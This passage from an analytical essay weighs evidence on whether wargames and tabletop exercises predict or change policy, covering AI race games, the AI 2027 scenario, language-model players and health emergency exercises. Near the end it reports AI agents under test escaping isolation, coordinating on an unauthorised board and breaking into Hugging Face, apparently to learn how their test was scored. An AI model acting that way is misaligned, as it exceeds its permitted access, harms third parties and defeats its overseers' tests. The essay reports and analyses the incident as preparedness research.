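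Independence is harder to achieve, because groups that play from the same script, under a facilitator with firm views about how China behaves, will tend to reach the same result for reasons unrelated to China's actual behavior. A common rough correction divides the number of games, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the results of any two games. If *r* is only 0.1, 43 games count as about eight independent ones, and the lower limit drops from 93% to about 70%. If *r* is 0.5, they count as about two, and the limit is 22%.

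Several facilitators could run the same scenario independently to find out how much the facilitator affects the results. They could also rewrite the script between games, keeping the central problem, to see how much the results depend on the script. Running more games with the same script would only show more precisely what that script produces.

### What facilitators can and can't report

Intelligence Rising is one of the most frequently repeated AI exercises, but nobody can apply this arithmetic to its results because Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly say that something happened "often" or in "quite a few games", without saying in how many of the 43 games. Their data are mainly the three facilitators' memories, with written forms for only 17 games.

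A facilitator is likely to remember a nuclear war better than a turn in which everyone waited. The forms should help, because facilitators used them to record how strongly eleven themes, such as espionage and international agreements, had featured in each game. Counts from those 17 forms would be better evidence than memories of all 43 games. If a race had developed in all 17 games, for example, the lower limit for the share of games with a race would be 84%, assuming that the games were independent and that facilitators hadn't filled in the form mainly after exciting ones.

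Some reported patterns come partly from the exercise's rules. For example, one finding is that nationalising an AI company is harder for America than for China. The facilitators made the American team pass extra checks, to represent opposition in Congress or a challenge in court, so the finding mostly reflects what the facilitators already believed.

One conclusion drawn from these exercises is that agreements to slow down usually fail because someone defects. But in some games, after the players signed a treaty, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, which may well have given some players the idea. The failure rate also depends on the number of parties. If each of four parties keeps its word 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four do so only 41% of the time. Most treaties in a game can therefore fail even if each player usually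 complies.

Patterns that the rules didn't require are more informative. The players running China's government and its AI company often spent most of their turns planning together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. This is good evidence of what the players thought China was like, but weak evidence about China itself, where no in-person games took place.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that the players' knowledge made the stories more realistic. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. They knew the subject better than most people, but many had probably also read the same warnings about an AI race. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences.

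The paper is most useful for its claims about structure. For example, it suggests that neither America nor China will feel safe unless each can credibly guarantee the other's independence. Readers can judge that claim by its reasoning, without relying on how many games ended in war. To support claims about how governments would decide, the designers would need to record every game, define the events of interest in advance and have outsiders count them from the recordings.

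### How to grade a story

Anyone can check a written scenario against events if it contains dates and quantities. The grader first lists the scenario's claims about a period and separates the definite ones from those too vague to be wrong. It is best to do this before the period ends, because afterwards a vague sentence is easy to read as a correct prediction. The grader marks claims such as "a company releases an AI agent that can use a computer" yes or no.

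For quantities, the grader can compare the actual rate of change with the rate in the scenario. If a test score rises from 40 to 80 within a year in the scenario but only reaches 66 in reality, it has gained 26 of the expected 40 points, or 65% of the scenario's pace.

The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 in this way and concluded that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It published a revision in July 2026, so the 65% is a first estimate, for 2025 only. AI 2027 places the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If the 65% pace had continued, the coder would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028. This is only a rough guide because, in the scenario, AI speeds up its own development, so an early delay could grow or shrink later.

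Whether 65% is a good result depends on what other people predicted. A forecaster who expected progress to be 50% faster than it was may still have done better than one who expected hardly any. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025, for example, greatly underestimated progress. A fair assessment would compare AI 2027's score with those of rival forecasts and a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

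An average can also hide large differences between measures. If one measure had run at 120% of the expected pace and another at 10%, the average would still be 65%, but the result would suggest that the authors had misunderstood how the two were connected. The authors also chose which claims to grade and how to weight them. They deserve credit for grading themselves and for reporting that their forecast was too fast, but an outsider could check whether other reasonable choices would give a very different number.

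The main limitation is that many people who reject the scenario's ending also expected AI agents to improve in 2025. A reader might give the scenario's general picture a 50% chance of being right. If an event in 2025 had an 80% chance of happening under that picture and a 70% chance otherwise, seeing it happen should raise her estimate to only about 53%. The controversial claims, about AI taking over AI research and governments failing to control it, would change her mind if they came true, but they concern 2027 and later.

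### Whether language models can replace players

Using language models as players is much easier than recruiting cabinet members, and a computer can run the game a thousand times overnight. This would solve the problem of too few runs if models made decisions the way people do.

Early comparisons of language models with human players were discouraging. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it made a team's decisions directly or first wrote out a discussion among the team's members. Those discussions were implausibly harmonious. Telling a model that its players were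 pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this study, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but its design is still good because people and models faced the same decisions.

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, have used models to help players instead. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people responded to a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. The players chose among assistants with different characters, such as a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Strategist. They rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, and three quarters of those who answered the survey said their assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered. Probably only four people answered, since three quarters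 of six is not a whole number.

The game tested how people work with AI, not whether AI behaves like people. During preparations, however, a small model, Mistral 7B, often recommended negotiation even when its assigned character should have preferred force. A larger model did so less often. An organiser who had filled a game with copies of the small model might have mistaken its tendency to recommend negotiation for evidence that the crisis favoured diplomacy.

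Brennan and colleagues also argue that a model's tendency to make things up is useful in a game, because someone has to invent events that fit the story. This is true for training, but it is a danger when the game is used for prediction, because the invented events only have to sound plausible and players may not notice when they are wrong. Only one of the six players, the most experienced with AI, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

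In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. RAND's human players never used nuclear weapons in the four political games of 1955 and 1956, but another RAND game, produced by its mathematicians and also played by people, opened with hydrogen bombs. Payne's games and the political games had different rules, and Payne had no human players for comparison, so the results don't show that models are more reckless than people.

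Models have been more useful where someone could check the results. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent over a year working with a university's emergency team to simulate the crowd at a graduation ceremony, eventually with 13,000 AI agents that moved around and talked to each other. They began with situations the team could compare with reality, and the team gradually came to trust the simulation. The team then used the results to train volunteers and plan evacuations, not to forecast an emergency. Li and colleagues note that researchers have usually judged such simulations by whether they seem coherent or plausible, which is weak evidence that real crowds would behave the same way.

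Nobody can check a simulated race to AGI against repeated real events, as they could a simulated university graduation. The nearest substitute would be to repeat Green's experiment with models as the role-players and see whether they also get about 62% of real conflicts right. Green published the outcomes of his conflicts, so they may have been in a model's training data. Researchers would instead need disputes that ended after the model's training or are still going on, and they would have to list the possible decisions before anyone knew the outcome. They could run human groups on the same disputes at the same time. If people and models made different mistakes, combining their predictions might work better than using either alone. If the models all made the same mistake, running the exercise a thousand times would make the wrong answer look certain without correcting it.

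## Whether exercises change what people and institutions do

An exercise can improve the response to a real crisis in two ways. Participants may remember what they practised and respond better. Or the organisers may record a gap, someone takes responsibility for it, the institution acts, and the action helps. The first route fails if people forget or change jobs, and the second fails if any step does. An institution can therefore have a very good after-action report but no *uptake*, meaning it never acts on the recommendations.

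Health researchers often judge training by a model from the educational researcher Donald Kirkpatrick, which has four levels: whether people liked the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether results improved. Most evaluations of exercises stop at the second level.

### What participants learn and how long they remember it

The most useful summary comes from emergency medicine. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies, three quarters of them American. Immediately after an exercise, participants generally knew more about emergency procedures, understood their own and others' roles better, and felt more confident. Organisations most often reported that they had found gaps in their plans. But only a few of the studies tracked participants once they were back at work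 or in a real emergency, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether the gains lasted or made any difference.

Later reviewers have had little more evidence to work with. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025) started from 353 search results and the 86 older studies, and only 15 met its criteria. According to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, the United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but there is little systematic data on which programmes work.

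Organisers usually have participants' ratings, and these are nearly always good. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in pandemic tabletops in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were now better prepared. But in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave their lowest marks to how well the exercises identified key gaps. If that is common, exercises are weakest at the step they depend on to change institutions.

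A few studies have a comparison group. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* (2026) describes a randomised trial in India with 60 nurse educators, half of whom took a 17-unit course combining online theory with practical simulation. Those who took the course did better than the others on knowledge, skills and attitudes, and on behaviour three months later. The reported statistics imply a gain in behaviour of about 2.4 standard deviations, twice the gain in knowledge. That is suspiciously large, since people rarely change what they do more than what they know. One of the reported significance levels also doesn't match its test statistic. Even if the result is right, it applies to a long course, and nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the simulation.

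A smaller study, of 40 nursing students, comes closer to isolating the effect of simulation. The students prepared for a bioterrorist attack through either a simulation or a conventional workshop. *Training Nurses for Disasters* (2025) reports that both groups improved, but that the simulation group retained more knowledge and had better practical skills.

Studies of training for births give some idea of which effects last. In *Helping Mothers Survive Bleeding After Birth*, health workers who practised on simulated emergencies knew more immediately afterwards, but nine months later their knowledge had fallen to its earlier level. They still handled a simulated haemorrhage better than before the training. In Tanzania, health workers took a similar one-day course followed by weekly drills for six to eight weeks, and *Predictors of change of health workers' knowledge and skills* reports that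 they retained most of both after ten months. The drills may explain the difference, though the two groups were never compared directly. Both studies concern clinical training, which is very different from a cabinet exercise about a rogue AI. If the same pattern holds there, an official who attends one two-hour tabletop will probably forget the facts within a year, and she won't have learned a physical skill that might last longer.

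### A bombing two months after two exercises

Real emergencies seldom follow an exercise closely enough for anyone to study the connection, but one did in Manchester in 2017. On 22 March, 108 health managers and commanders took part in Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise about two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties in total. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff worked in real time through a simulated bombing and shooting with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 more needed hospital treatment.

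*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all in Manchester, who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training at 3.61 on average, against 3.06 for the 50 who hadn't. This was the only clear difference among 18 comparisons, and its p-value of 0.001 was low enough to survive a correction for the number of comparisons. The two groups rated their own performance in the response almost identically, at 4.06 and 3.94.

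Survey respondents who had practised felt better trained but didn't think they had done better. The exercises may have made no difference to performance, or they may have helped everyone, because staff who had missed them worked beside colleagues who had been there. One consultant recalled others saying they were glad he or she had come, "because you knew what you were doing". Help that spreads this way makes the two groups look alike, so the survey could have missed a real effect.

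The interviews are better evidence, because they describe particular actions. Both exercises had tested a new plan that fixed in advance how many casualties each hospital would take, so that ambulance controllers wouldn't have to phone round for beds. The plan was still unfinished in May, but managers used it anyway, and one interviewee said they would not have dared to without Socrates. Staff had also used the two months to fix problems with the blood supply. One clinician said they had learned from Socrates to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and that this saved lives.

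The evidence is what people remembered months later about an event they were proud of, so Skryabina and colleagues are too generous in calling it "strong objective evidence". Several of the researchers also worked for the department that had delivered the exercises, though not on the delivery teams. Still, the case shows every step of the institutional route: a plan, a test, corrections, use on the night and a plausible benefit.

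Another exercise in the same city revealed a problem that was not fixed. In 2016, a police exercise called Winchester Accord showed that the duty officer in charge of the first response to a terrorist attack could become overloaded and fail to keep the other services informed. The same thing happened on the night of the bombing, and fire crews took about two hours to reach the arena. The public inquiry into the attack found that the services had not learned the lesson. People were already working on the casualty plan and needed the results of an exercise to finish it, whereas the duty officer's problem involved several services and nobody was waiting for the results.

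### Cygnus and the Covid-19 Inquiry

In October 2016, just over three years before Covid-19 arrived, Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had by then completed only eight of Exercise Cygnus's 22 recommendations. A board that ministers set up in 2017 to improve readiness for pandemic influenza was responsible for following up the exercise, but it stopped meeting for about a year while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Making someone responsible for an exercise's recommendations does little if their staff are then moved to another emergency.

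Councils would have had to carry out much of the response, but the Inquiry heard that Whitehall had kept the lessons from them, as Peters reports in *Lloyd*, an article in The MJ. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, says the Inquiry found a failure to learn fully from past exercises and outbreaks.

A count of completed recommendations gives them all equal weight, though, and at least one piece of the work mattered a great deal. Cygnus led officials to draft an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic. In March 2020 the government adapted the draft into the Coronavirus Act, which became law within a week of its introduction.

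Completing all 22 recommendations would still have left Britain prepared mainly for influenza. Researchers on organisational learning distinguish *single-loop learning*, in which people correct a fault in a plan, from *double-loop learning*, in which they question the plan's assumptions. Cygnus produced single-loop learning. The assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza, and that containing it would be impossible, came from the national risk assessment. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the health department had failed to consider how to prevent or limit a pandemic from a new pathogen, or what effects the countermeasures might have. In April 2022 a government board noted that officials had still not fully assessed the risks of measures such as lockdown. Those measures partly accounted for a 25% fall in national output between February and April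 2020. Participants in Alice, a smaller exercise in 2016, had considered a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but the exercise had far less influence on planning.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends a pandemic exercise for the whole country at least every three years. After any civil emergency exercise, each government should publish the findings within three months and then, according to the Inquiry's *About this module*, an action plan setting out who will take which steps. Patient Safety Learning (2024), a charity, puts the deadline for the action plan at six months after the exercise.

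By that standard, Exercise Pegasus is a mixed case. The government's full report is due more than a year after the main phase ended. But the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) shows that, before Pegasus began, officials had planned to delay the pandemic strategy until they could include the exercise's interim findings. An exercise is much more likely to change something when its results feed into a document already in preparation.

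### Crimson Contagion

The American counterpart, Crimson Contagion, took place much closer to the pandemic. The US health department ran it from January to August 2019, with federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals taking part. In the simulated outbreak, an influenza virus from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, too little money, and an inability to make or import enough protective equipment quickly. The New York Times published the draft in March 2020, when all of these problems were occurring in the response to COVID-19.

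The common description of Crimson Contagion as a warning that the government ignored is partly unfair, because no government could have rebuilt its supply of masks between October and January. It could have decided who was in charge, which takes few resources. The shortage of equipment was already known. The national stockpile had released tens of millions of masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. The exercise provided a new record of a gap that officials had left open for ten years and would probably have continued to leave open without the virus.

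### Dark Winter and the smallpox stockpile

Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise in which players ran out of smallpox vaccine, is the best-known example of an exercise said to have changed policy. Its organisers briefed Congress and the vice president, and by the end of the year the government was buying enough vaccine for every American. This timing suggests that the exercise influenced the decision but does not prove it.

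The timing weakens the case that Dark Winter led the government to expand its vaccine stockpile. In September 2000, nine months before the exercise, the government had already ordered 40 million doses of a new vaccine, with delivery to begin in 2004. It made no large addition to that order until after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters, which killed five people that autumn. In November 2001 the health department ordered a further 155 million doses. Fear of bioterrorism would probably have produced a large programme even without an exercise.

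Dark Winter may have had more effect on what the money bought. The letters contained anthrax, which doesn't pass from person to person, and nobody had attacked the United States with smallpox, yet smallpox became at least as urgent a priority. Officials who had just seen a simulated smallpox epidemic run out of control had a reason to prioritise it. But so did anyone who had read the intelligence reports about the Soviet smallpox programme, so the exercise's influence is plausible but not demonstrated.

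The government also found it easier to buy smallpox vaccine than to get people to take it. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers, but fewer than 40,000 accepted. Those asked had to weigh a known risk of side effects against an attack that few of them expected. No attack came, so the stockpile has never been tested as intended, although in 2022 the government used a newer vaccine from it against mpox.

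### The SIGMA games

The SIGMA games suggest that exercises can have little effect even when the right people attend. The American military ran these games in the Pentagon during the 1960s to explore a war in Vietnam. Participants in the second game of 1964, held that September, included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. In the game, bombing the North failed to stop it from supporting the insurgents in the South, and the United States was drawn into sending more and more troops.

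Six months after the exercise, the United States began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam, and by 1968 it had more than half a million troops in South Vietnam. Some of the people who made or advised on these decisions had attended the exercise.

In February 1965, Bundy recommended bombing to President Johnson while admitting that it might fail, and put the chance of success somewhere between 25% and 75%. He thought it would be worth doing even if it failed, because the United States would be seen to have tried. Since he already accepted that bombing might fail, a game that showed it failing was unlikely to change his mind. The game would have had to show that failure was worse than he supposed, or that leaving Vietnam was better.

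The SIGMA games also look better in hindsight. Historians remember them because the war went much as the players had feared, but an official in 1964 had no way of knowing that it would.

### From an AI exercise to a playbook

On 13 June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours on an attack involving an AI system. CISA held a second exercise that September, on an incident in the financial sector. In January 2025 it published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents, provides checklists of what to report, and describes what CISA will do with the reports.

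This is the best-documented case of uptake from an AI exercise, but CISA had announced the playbook at the time of the first exercise, so the exercises at most improved its contents. If CISA published the draft that participants started with, readers could see which checklists changed and judge how much the exercises helped.

The published playbook is evidence that CISA acted, but not that anyone follows it or that it has helped. There is no public evidence that a company has used the checklists in a serious AI incident. A voluntary system also depends on having staff available to respond, and CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

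### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies also hold their own exercises, but little about them is public. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The story, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), describes them as planning for a public and political revolt. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

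Axios' story rests mostly on unnamed insiders. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* and Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* both repeat Axios' account, so they don't confirm it independently. Entrepreneur adds a comment from Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet "far-fetched".

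If Axios is right, the planning is mainly meant to educate members of Congress. Executives believe that regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. This is a shrewd use of an exercise, because the Coronavirus Act shows how quickly a government will adopt a draft that is ready when a crisis begins. A legislature with no draft of its own may well take one from the industry it is trying to regulate. These exercises could therefore affect institutions considerably without making a disaster less likely. Congressional staff could rehearse the same event with advisers who don't work for the companies.

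### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A real incident has already tested some predictions that participants in AI exercises had made. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

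Slow attribution troubled players most in RAND's Robot Insurgency, where they waited a week of fictional time to learn that an AI was behind the attack. In July, attribution took nine days from the start of the real intrusion and four from its public disclosure. The real delay is in one way more worrying, because a developer can, at least in principle, check its own records of what its agents did, whereas a government investigating an unknown attacker has to work back from the damage.

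The incident also supports a complaint made in both the American and European exercises, that governments would have to rely on the developer's account. OpenAI itself connected the attack to its agents. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joining the attack.

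Other features fit the exercises less well. RAND's players spent much of their time on China, which had no part in this. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was being scored, which is far from seizing factories, as in Robot Insurgency. Someone who had prepared for that scenario might have planned how to protect power stations but not how to check whether a test environment leaked.

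Players were right about attribution, but that doesn't mean they influenced anything. Investigators of ordinary cyberattacks have struggled with attribution for decades, so the difficulty was predictable without an exercise. Others had reached similar conclusions by other means. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had argued a year earlier for emergency protocols in case people lost control of an AI. Crediting an exercise would require a plan that came out of it and a record of someone using that plan in July, and no such record is public. OpenAI did pause some of its training afterwards, but the break-in itself could have prompted that.

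### A plan for finding out

An organiser can collect most of the missing evidence for little more than the cost of the exercise. This applies, for example, to the ministry that wanted to know how quickly it and two AI companies would warn each other about a dangerous failure.

Before the briefing, each of the 12 participants spends ten minutes writing down how likely they think company A would be to warn company B within a day, how soon they think the law requires a company to report, and which gaps they already know about. The ministry could add the questionnaire from *Evaluation of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and Reedy, 2020), which measures how prepared staff feel and includes a part to complete before the exercise. Participants answer again at the end of the day and nine months later, by which time much of the knowledge may have gone, as the studies of birth training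 suggest. If 24 people are suitable, the ministry can draw lots for the 12 places and put the same questions to the rest.

The list of known gaps matters because organisers like to take credit for any gap that comes up during an exercise. If nine people had written before the exercise that the reporting rules were unclear, the exercise didn't reveal that problem.

Each recommendation then gets an owner, who should be a person and not a department, with a deadline and a test that could fail.

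| Finding | Owner | Due | Test after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have no duty to report within the hour | The ministry's legal director | Draft rule in six months | A company reports a mock failure to the right official within the hour |
| Company A would not warn company B | Both heads of security | Signed procedure in three months | B receives a mock warning the same day |
| Company A could not tell whether its own model was responsible | A's head of security | Complete logs in four months | Staff trace a planted intrusion within a day |

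Owners should be free to reject a recommendation if they publish the reason. Some recommendations are bad, and an official who has to accept all of them will probably complete only the easy ones. When an owner leaves, the ministry should name a successor in the same week. Moving an owner's staff to other work should also require a minister's written approval. That requirement might have made the pause after Cygnus harder to overlook.

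After a year, someone who didn't organise the exercise runs the tests and asks whether the ministry would have made the changes anyway. That is hard to answer, but choosing at random which gaps the exercise covers would help and takes little extra work. Suppose the ministry knows of 20 gaps beforehand. It draws lots to choose ten, and the organisers build the scenario around those. A year later, it has closed eight of those ten and five of the others. The difference is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 20, so it could easily be luck. If four ministries did the same and got the same rates, the standard error would fall to about 10 points, and the result would be fairly convincing. The ministries would have to exclude any gap too dangerous to leave to chance, and close it at once.

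If a real failure happens first, the ministry should keep a log of which plans people opened, when, and what they did differently as a result. In Manchester, researchers had to reconstruct this from interviews that began five months later.
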